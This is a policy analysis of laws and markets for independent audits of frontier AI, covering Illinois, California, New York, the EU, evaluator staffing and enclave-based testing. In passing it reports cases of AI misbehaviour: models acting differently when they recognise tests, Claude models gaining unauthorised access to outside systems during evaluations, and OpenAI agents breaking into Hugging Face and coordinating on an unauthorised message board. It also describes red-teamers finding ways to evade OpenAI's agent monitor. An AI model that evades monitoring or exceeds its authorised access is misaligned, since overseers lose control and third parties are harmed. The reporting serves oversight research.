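The audit requirement covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act's definitions closely follow those in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The revenue test exempts small firms, but a company such as Safe Superintelligence could train a very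 powerful model and still earn too little to need an audit. The law may therefore miss companies that customers cannot influence either.

Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Each large developer must publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft, governs itself, uses outside evaluators and handles the dangers of models it uses internally. From 1 January 2028, the developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows the framework.

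According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, a summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be published and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Customers and rivals will be able to read these reports, unlike those covered by California's law.

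The act also regulates auditors' access and record retention. Auditors need to see unredacted material because the passages a developer redacts are likely to describe its most sensitive safeguards. An auditor who saw only the published framework could not check whether those safeguards existed.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of that revenue, or about the price of an AAL-2 audit. A developer that considered only the money might find paying the fine as cheap as admitting a thorough auditor. Bad publicity and larger fines for repeated violations make that a poor long-term strategy, but the penalties alone give an auditor little leverage in a dispute over access.

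The new business is also modest. Six developers that each bought one AAL-2 audit a year would spend a total of about $6 million, and a narrow check against a written framework could cost less. Still, a few specialist evaluators could plan around this regular work if there are enough qualified auditors by 2028.

### Passing a weak framework

Under the Illinois act, the auditor judges the developer against a framework that the developer wrote. Suppose a developer promises to test each model's ability to assist cyberattacks and to have senior staff review the results. If the tests reveal serious dangers and the senior staff read the report but launch the model anyway, the auditor can still truthfully report that the company followed its framework.

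A rival makes a stricter promise not to release any model that could help a beginner break into a power company's network, and to run 20 tests to make sure. It runs only 19, so it fails its audit. Someone who compared only the two audit results would trust the wrong company. If that happens often, developers will learn to make vague promises that are hard to break.

This is a serious objection to treating a pass as proof of safety, but the audits can still be useful. The law specifies the subjects that a framework must cover, so a developer cannot leave out theft or internal use altogether. Auditors can also catch a developer that promises strict control over its models' weights while hundreds of contractors can copy them, though an AAL-1 audit might miss this. The frameworks are public, so critics can point out which are weak, and the audits provide evidence of which promises the companies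 keep.

Lawmakers could go further by requiring evaluators to test the models themselves. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of models every four months. As of September 2026 Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI preferred a narrower version. Such tests can reveal a dangerous model even if its developer has kept every promise. Someone must still decide which results are unacceptable, and if the law leaves that decision to developers, they will again set the standard they are judged by.

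### What California's advisers want next

Another remedy is for the state to write the standard. In his order, Newsom asked for advice on several possible changes to the law, including requiring large developers to have IVOs on site and having IVOs verify the companies' safety frameworks. The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November 2026, and Newsom released it two days later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) notes that Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the report.

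The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and that developers have their models independently tested and verified throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and assess developers continually, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. The report also suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors to developers, which would make it harder for a developer to reward leniency with repeat business.

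This is much closer to regulatory markets than SB 813 is, because developers would have to use a licensed private verifier. It would strengthen evaluators' bargaining power more than the Illinois act does, since a developer could not escape a demanding IVO by hiring an unlicensed firm, and regulators would see the full findings even if the developer disliked them. The state could order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, so an auditor's warning might lead to much more than a fine.

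None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to carry the plan forward. Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks a court challenge is a bigger threat to it than action by Congress.

### Europe tests the models

The European Union already has rules on outside testing of models. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance another way.

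Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, as well as running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant danger, experience testing models and adequate security. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable model that has already been assessed. It can also skip it if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified.

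The second exemption stops a shortage of evaluators from blocking every launch. It also weakens the evaluators' bargaining position, because a company whose terms are too unattractive for any evaluator to accept may launch without one. A company that does so must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Signatories to the code agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to a model after its release, including access to its written reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test a model and publish their findings responsibly, a protection that a small evaluator might not have been able to negotiate alone.

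External evaluators' reports go to the European AI Office where confidentiality agreements allow. Companies publish summaries of their own risk reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois, although the European testing requirement is much more flexible.

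### New York and Congress

New York dropped a proposed audit requirement from its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The state is also setting up a public evaluator, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help state officials review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Because it will review the frameworks themselves, it could criticise a weak one that an Illinois auditor would have to pass. But it does less to create a market, since developers do not have to buy anything from private evaluators.

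No federal law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, and the FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December 2026. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and saw California's laws as a sign of what other states, and possibly Congress, would do.

One state's requirement can have national effects in the meantime. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois share nearly identical definitions, and that OpenAI has endorsed this common approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. A developer that offers the same model throughout the country can show its Illinois audit to customers anywhere. SB 813 also directs California's agency to let companies reuse substantially similar audits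 where practicable. Reusing audits reduces the cost of complying in several states, but it could also lead customers and regulators elsewhere to rely on a weak Illinois audit.

As of early December 2026, no state had combined a requirement that AI developers buy audits, a licensing requirement for auditors and a safety standard written by someone other than the developer.

| Regime and status | Who must buy | Who may sell | What is checked | What is published |
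|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315. Law, with audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Qualified third parties with no financial interest in the developer | Whether the developer follows its own framework | A summary and a redacted audit report |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813. Law, with registration compulsory from January 2029 | Nobody | Registered auditors, who can also apply for IVO status | Controls needed to comply with state law | Details of auditors. Audit reports go to the client |
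| California's November 2026 recommendations. Not law | Major frontier developers | Licensed IVOs | Compliance with standards set by the state | Not settled. Regulators would get unredacted findings |
| Massachusetts Senate bill. Not law as of September 2026 | Frontier developers | Independent evaluators | The models themselves, every four months | Depends on the final text |
| New York RAISE Act. Law, in effect from January 2027 | Nobody | No audit rules | A state-backed centre evaluates systems and helps review frameworks | Developers' frameworks and transparency reports |
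| EU Code of Practice. In operation, voluntary to sign | Signatories with the most capable models, with exemptions | Evaluators with relevant expertise and adequate security | Systemic risks of the model | Summaries of developers' reports, where necessary |

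## The case that a verification market is premature or the wrong instrument

Audit laws depend on tests that work, and some critics of a verification market think today's tests are too unreliable to sell. Others say auditors have no agreed standard to apply, or that checking dangerous models is a job for governments. People who hold one of these views often reject another. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, dislikes both private assessments and government testing.

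### Tests that may not predict behaviour

Suppose an AI agent wrongly deletes files in one task out of 10,000. An evaluator who runs 1,000 test tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no deletions, because 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.90. If customers then give the agent 10 million tasks, it will wrongly delete files in about 1,000 of them. An evaluator who ran 30,000 tests and saw no deletions could be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. But that confidence would apply only to tasks like those in the test, and customers will use the agent for others.

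Extra runs don't help if the agent recognises a test and behaves differently. The evaluator then measures how the model behaves under observation, but the buyer wants to know how it behaves when it isn't being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models have become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching, as NPR reported in September 2026. METR (2026) raised this problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

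METR staff then reviewed the part of that report on misalignment, the danger that models act against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic could apply the same methods to a much more capable model next year and wrongly conclude that the risk is low.

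That review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Deeper access helps, but it doesn't settle everything. Anthropic also shared extensive confidential data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even with the additional data, METR did not give a firm answer on whether they had.

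Small choices in test design can also change the result. In November, Anthropic warned that scores may depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on how the answers are arranged, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A test that counts refusals would give top marks to a model that refuses every question about suicide, even though it would not help a person in crisis. Two competent evaluators could therefore sell a customer opposite verdicts on the same model.

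Tests can even cause the harm they are meant to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One outside partner had built all four evaluations, and its mistake contributed to the incidents. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. The involvement of another evaluator, METR, helped bring the fourth to light, because Anthropic came across more transcripts while gathering material for it.

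### What evaluators can honestly sell now

These weaknesses most undermine the claim that a model is safe. No evaluator in 2026 can honestly sell assurance that a highly capable model will never act against its developer's intentions, regardless of who pays or what the law requires.

Narrower claims are easier to support. If the carmaker's evaluator runs 3,000 varied simulated journeys and the assistant never gives a dangerous instruction, the failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.1%. The carmaker may find that result worth buying, as long as it doesn't assume the same rate holds under other conditions.

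A test that finds flaws is also more informative than one that finds none. A tester who gets past a monitoring system shows that it can be evaded, even if nobody knows how well the test represents ordinary use. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI could start to fix before the science of evaluation improved.

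An auditor can check a company's reasoning as well as its models. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This kind of review needs expertise and access to the underlying evidence, but not a perfect test.

Some researchers who criticise evaluations also defend them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was now "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said that evaluations were among the industry's best evidence about safety, but that it was hard to say at any given time whether they were sufficient.

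Stated assurance levels are supposed to stop sellers from turning limited findings into broad promises. An informed reader of a report labelled AAL-1 knows that the auditor relied heavily on the company's word and could have missed deliberate concealment. But the label only works if it stays attached to the conclusion, and AI companies have a poor record of keeping such qualifications. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes companies that test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim the models have broad abilities such as reasoning.

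### When a certificate makes buyers less safe

A certificate reduces a long report to a pass, which makes it easy to trust too much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten of 100 AI products are dangerous. Without certificates, buyers supervise every product closely and prevent accidents with eight of the ten. Auditors then catch three of the dangerous products and certify the other seven. If buyers stop supervising certified products, all seven can cause accidents, up from two before the audits. If buyers supervise them as closely as before, the number is one or two.

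In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that competition would push a market towards such weak audits, because verification organisations would do the minimum the government allows and compete on speed and cost. Some customers might prefer a lenient verifier, because they would not bear the full cost of an accident. Scholl also does not expect penalties to keep auditors careful. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000.

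Legal requirements might strengthen audits or turn them into a formality. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries about companies testing models for show and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the station that organisations assessed only because the law requires it are more likely to do the minimum. Assessors may then struggle to persuade them to make deeper changes.

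The danger of false confidence is a strong argument against a simple badge for a whole model or company, but a much weaker one against a detailed report for an insurer or a carmaker's engineers, who can see from it what the evaluator did not test and keep their own precautions.

### Auditing without a settled standard

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies, argues that AI lacks the standards needed for audits. "In order to audit something, you need to have a standard," its policy chief, Aaron Cooper, said in *BSA Calls for Congress To Follow Globally Interoperable Standards When Developing Legislation* (Ng, 2024). BSA (2024) accepts that audits are common in finance and cybersecurity, where strong standards and oversight already exist. For AI, it prefers impact assessments, in which a company examines the risks of its own system.

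Other trade associations made the same argument against the Illinois audit law in 2026. The Chamber of Progress called its audit requirements "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. NetChoice (2026) pointed out that the bill banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk without specifying whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe was reasonable. It predicted that audits against such terms would become theatre. CCIA (2026), which represents communications and technology firms, asked the governor to veto the bill and first study, as Virginia is doing, whether credible auditors exist and what standards they would use. CTA (2026), the Consumer Technology Association, wanted Illinois to wait and see how the California and New York laws worked.

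Rules that arrive too early could do lasting damage. If a law names the tests available in 2026, auditors may have to keep running them after researchers have found better ones. Each state may also write its own version, which could duplicate work. *BSA Calls for California To Treat Cybersecurity Audits Under Existing Standards* (Mui, 2025) reports that Kate Goodloe of BSA called California's rules on cybersecurity audits costly and duplicative. Duplication is especially wasteful when auditors are scarce. Suppose five states each demanded a separate AAL-2 audit of the same developer, each occupying eight people for four months. The audits would take 160 person-months of expert work, compared with 32 for a single shared audit, and would probably uncover little more.

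Sacks has gone further and dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Eastland also reports that Trump administration officials distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Those ties are a reason to want evaluators with varied views and funding, but they don't show that the evaluators' results are wrong. Trump still endorsed outside auditors in the White House accord.

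In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said it was up to developers to make their products safe. But developers use many of the same methods as outside evaluators, so if those methods are pseudoscience, developers can't rely on them either. BSA's alternative has a similar gap, because a company that assesses its own system still needs a standard for which risks are acceptable.

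Supporters of the Illinois law reply that it gives auditors time to prepare. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that audits don't begin until 2028 and expects the law to speed up development of standards and expertise. The work is also narrower than the critics suggest. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, assess its internal controls and identify material deviations. Much of this work is comparing records with written commitments, which auditors in other industries do routinely. NetChoice's objection to the term "unreasonable" risk is stronger, because different auditors are likely to interpret it differently until someone defines it.

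OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill despite the trade associations' opposition. Their endorsements suggest that companies can buy the audits, though both can afford compliance costs that would strain a smaller rival.

Waiting for a finished standard also has a drawback, because people learn what a standard should contain by doing the work. AEF-1, a standard that evaluators developed for themselves, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A committee that had never evaluated a model could only have guessed at that number. Boiler inspection in Germany likewise began with the businesses themselves. FedRAMP is a counterexample, since its requirements came first, but it could draw on existing federal security rules, and AI evaluators have fewer rules to draw on.

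The lack of a settled standard is therefore a good reason to delay heavy fines and official pass marks, and to let one audit count in several states, but it doesn't justify the carmaker waiting. The carmaker and its evaluator can agree in a contract on how to measure driver distraction, and change the method next year if it works badly.

### Leaving dangerous models to government

Even a perfect standard would not give a private evaluator the right to enter a developer's offices. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts AI evaluators, whose access depends on company policy, with bank examiners, who work under strict rules on independence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence,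 saying it could help competitors, so most outsiders could not judge how convincing the conclusion was.

A government institute could have legal authority to see such evidence and act on it without publishing it. It could also use classified knowledge about weapons, and it would not lose income by failing a developer's model. A market offers little benefit for the biological-weapons tests that Thurnherr and colleagues would keep in-house, because few people may know enough to design them and the government can't share the details with competing firms.

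Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan, wants a single independent federal agency with the power to inspect AI companies, block releases and order shutdowns, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to letting companies proceed until a third party shows that a system is dangerous, because this puts the burden of proof on the public. A private market could not shift that burden to companies on its own, because an evaluator has no power to stop a company from building a model without evidence that it is safe.

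But moving the tests into government would not make them more accurate. The same essay quotes the UK AI Security Institute's statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". Accidents can also happen in government tests. The institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during the institute's cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model.

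Public institutes also compete for scarce experts, often on lower pay, and if they fall behind, every release is delayed. Sacks made this argument in August 2026 against a proposed regulator that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he also predicted that the regulator would end up serving the large companies it was supposed to control. As a technology investor, Sacks has a financial interest in light regulation, but FedRAMP's years of delay show that the concern about queues is reasonable.

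Sacks fears that political control would lead officials to refuse to approve a model until its developer suppressed opinions they disliked. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the US government has already restricted models abruptly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security in barring foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation. If an institute failed a model on classified evidence, customers might be told as little as Anthropic was.

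The argument for government is strongest where a test needs state secrets or the result may require someone to stop a release. In those cases, it counts against relying on any private market, however careful the auditors are. It is much weaker for ordinary products. Even if an institute established that the model beneath the carmaker's assistant gives no useful help with nerve agents, the carmaker would still need someone to measure how long drivers look away from the road.

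## What limits supply: people, access, time or money

Government institutes and private evaluators recruit from the same small group of experts, so moving tests from one to the other would not create more testers. Extra money might, but only if evaluators are short of money. A donor could double an evaluator's budget and see no increase in completed audits the following year because the evaluator could not find suitable people, developers would not give the new staff access, or the models were released before the staff could finish.

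### People

Specialist evaluators have few staff, though some have been hiring. METR had fewer than 50 in October 2026, and AVERI's launch budget covered 14 people. Apollo Research (2024) reported hiring five full-time staff in six months. It had three people in its new San Francisco office and aimed for ten or more by the end of 2026, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, tripled its AI team in 2025, according to Mueller and Donoughe's *2025 in Review* (2026).

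Fewer people are available for audits than these numbers suggest. Apollo now ranks evaluations as its second priority, behind research into why models might come to deceive their developers, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. It also employs people to build monitoring software and work on policy.

The British assurance sector is much larger by comparison, with an estimated 12,500 workers, but few of them could audit a frontier developer. Firms told the UK government that they struggled to attract and keep people with the right skills even for ordinary assurance work, and smaller firms found it especially hard. An auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and technical standards, and also has to judge a system's wider effects on society. A data scientist or an internal auditor starts with only some of these skills. Britain's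 occupational standards list the skills separately, but they don't mention AI auditing or describe the combination it requires.

The same gap exists between organisations. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?*, an opinion article by two founders of an AI assurance company, says that large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules, while evaluation laboratories know how models behave. The founders expect accounting firms to hire technical experts fairly easily but to have difficulty fitting those experts' judgements into an audit method that meets professional standards. Illinois law bars auditors from sharing a financial interest with developers. The founders think this rules out many laboratories because of their research ties to developers, but that goes too far, since a research partnership doesn't always involve a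 shared financial interest.

AI companies compete with evaluators for the same people, and Barnes of METR has said the companies' rising pay makes recruitment harder. AI companies can also try to buy an entire evaluator. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, and in November 2026 it became one of OpenAI's four outside assessors.

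### Access

In a public online discussion in 2024, an Anthropic employee said that no outside organisation could yet perform a full audit of an AI company. Anthropic had promised to seek outside experts' comments on its safety reports and was funding new evaluators.

A METR employee replied that METR was short of staff and couldn't promise thorough evaluations to every leading developer at short notice. But the employee thought developers' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger constraint than METR's capacity or expertise. Some useful checks needed very little labour, such as reviewing a company's test plans or placing one METR employee inside the company to observe how it worked.

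The two positions are compatible. Nobody in 2024 had the staff and methods for a full audit, but the smaller checks mostly needed a developer's permission. Developers who refused permission also kept evaluators from getting the experience they would need for a full audit later.

Developers have since allowed much of what the METR employee asked for. METR staff spent weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, and Anthropic promised Accenture's embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work with its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). A year earlier, the deepest private arrangements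 that Brundage and colleagues knew of included none of these.

This access still has limits that extra staff cannot overcome. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI, but the agreed first phase covers a single training run. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the restrictions might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. If so, six specialists could spend four months at OpenAI without answering their main question.

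Ordinary assurance firms have a milder version of this problem. According to the UK government, some clients withhold information because they consider it confidential or don't understand the risks of their own systems. Others have no established way to record information about their systems. For example, a software supplier that didn't save its test results can't show them to a carmaker's auditor, even if it wants to cooperate.

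Whether hiring or access is the tighter limit depends on the evaluator. METR had unusually good access in 2026 and described hiring as its central constraint. A new evaluator without METR's reputation could hire ten excellent researchers and still lack access to confidential material for them to examine.

### Time

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which they should work. SecureBio, which helped write it, groups the requirements under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

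SecureBio asks developers for a model as close as possible to the version customers will use, and for another version without safety filters, so it can measure what a user could do after getting past the filters. It refuses any payment that depends on the results. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a public report, but not unfavourable findings. The report has to state which versions SecureBio tested, how long it had access to them, and whether that access was enough.

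AEF-1 makes poor evaluation conditions visible, though it cannot force developers to provide good ones. Before the release of OpenAI's Astra model, SecureBio agreed to a five-business-day evaluation and reduced the scope of its work to fit. It received only four days, compared with the 20 or more that are often necessary under AEF-1, NPR reported, citing SecureBio's disclosure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, and he expected this to get worse.

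More staff can make up for only some of the missing time. Suppose an evaluation would take five people 20 business days, or 100 person-days. Twenty-five people could finish it in four days, but only if no task had to wait for another. Experts can't grade answers that the model hasn't produced yet, and early results often determine which tests to run next.

Short notice also means evaluators need spare staff. If three developers announce releases in the same fortnight, an evaluator needs three teams at once, and two of them may have nothing to test the following month. A donor might pay for idle teams, but a commercial evaluator would have to raise its prices to cover them.

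Developers choose their own release dates, so when evaluators are short of time, it is largely because they have little bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Another remedy, proposed by Apollo, is for outsiders to assess a model while the developer is still training it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the assessors would examine checkpoints and training data, then review how the developer responded to warning signs. Because this work would happen during training, it need not delay the release. But the developer would have to reveal far more than it does for a test of the finished model, so this approach saves time only where developers grant that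 much access.

An investigation can be rushed even when it has no release date to meet. In summer 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to study how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

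The extra days improved the evidence considerably. The investigators first worked with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For their last visit, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 records, covering agents that had used an unauthorised message board. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' plan and learned only on that visit that it was an agent's name, so a team that had left after two days might have published the mistake.

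### How many specialists would be enough

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an assessment in which six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months, a total of 24 person-months. At that rate, four assessments a year at each of six companies would take 576 person-months. That would require 48 outside specialists working full time, or eight per company.

Specialists can't spend the whole year on assessments, because they also take holidays, train new colleagues and develop better tests. The last column of the table assumes that they spend 60% of their time on assessments.

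| Assessments | Person-months a year | Specialists who do nothing else | Specialists at 60% of their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year at each of six companies | 144 | 12 | 20 |
| Two a year at each of six companies | 288 | 24 | 40 |
| Four a year at each of six companies | 576 | 48 | 80 |
| Four a year at six companies, with teams of ten | 960 | 80 | 133 |
| Four a year at each of twelve companies | 1,152 | 96 | 160 |

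Four assessments a year at six companies would occupy roughly all of METR's staff if they did nothing else. If specialists spent a more realistic 60% of their time on assessments, the work would need 80 of them, more than METR's staff, the 14 people in AVERI's launch budget and the ten that Apollo wanted in San Francisco combined. Apollo also has staff in London, but many people at all three organisations do other work.

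Four assessments a year seems plausible. Apollo's pilot covers only whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice. Separate teams might have to examine biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. But some assessments will be much shorter. Transluce's first engagement at OpenAI lasts six weeks, according to thezvi, and a team of six would use only about eight person-months on an assessment of that length.

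Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at this scale. At the cost per person implied by AVERI's launch budget, 80 specialists would cost about $37 million a year, and METR's recent commitments alone would cover that for almost two years. Computing would add $9.6 million if each of 24 assessments used $400,000 worth of AI services, about what the investigators at OpenAI used in six days. Six large AI companies could easily afford the total, although donors might not want to pay it every year.

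Recruitment would take longer than fundraising. If three evaluators each hired at the pace Apollo reported in 2024, together they would add 30 people a year. Even if nobody left, they would need about 19 months to add 48 specialists and 32 months to add 80. Illinois requires audits only once a year, with the first due in 2028. Twenty additional specialists might be enough for those audits, and the three evaluators could hire that many in eight months.

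So the shortage at the frontier is only dozens of people. Evaluators could probably fill it within two or three years if developers gave the recruits enough access to learn the work.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Access is poor partly because both sides have secrets. An evaluator that sends its questions through a developer's ordinary service reveals them to the developer. The questions may then end up in the training data for later models, deliberately or by accident, and those models could score well without being any safer. The evaluator could protect its questions by running the model on its own computers, but developers almost never hand over a frontier model's weights.

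*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this problem that AVERI and Google tried in August 2026. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, on questions that no model had processed before. The questions came from AILuminate, a set of safety tests made by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so even the computer's owner cannot read it.

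The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One side sets up the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed digital fingerprint of its software. If the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on, nobody has swapped in a program that copies the secrets.
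4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides first exchange mock versions of the model or the questions to practise on.
5. Both sides send their material to the enclave in encrypted form. They may hide parts of their code from each other, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each side reviews the code it is allowed to see and approves it.
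7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides chose in advance.

In the pilot, only AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded them. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. MINT Research notes that nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how the model performed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of the same model, using its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

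This was an advance on a 2024 demonstration that used GPT-2, an old and freely available model, and five rows of test data. But the pilot did not fully meet its design. Gemini relies on some proprietary code that Google could not replace in time, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that every hidden part used only approved functions. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint. And the enclave ran on Google's cloud, where Google's own services verified the fingerprint, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing more than the design intends.

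Model size is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips just to hold its weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May research meeting on checking AI systems, describes current enclaves as generally impractical for models of that size. Trask and colleagues plan to try groups of connected chips next.

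The main bottleneck was the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. Standard contracts and reusable code would help, because lawyers and engineers would not have to start again for each test. Encryption slows the computer by less than 5%, according to figures the paper cites.

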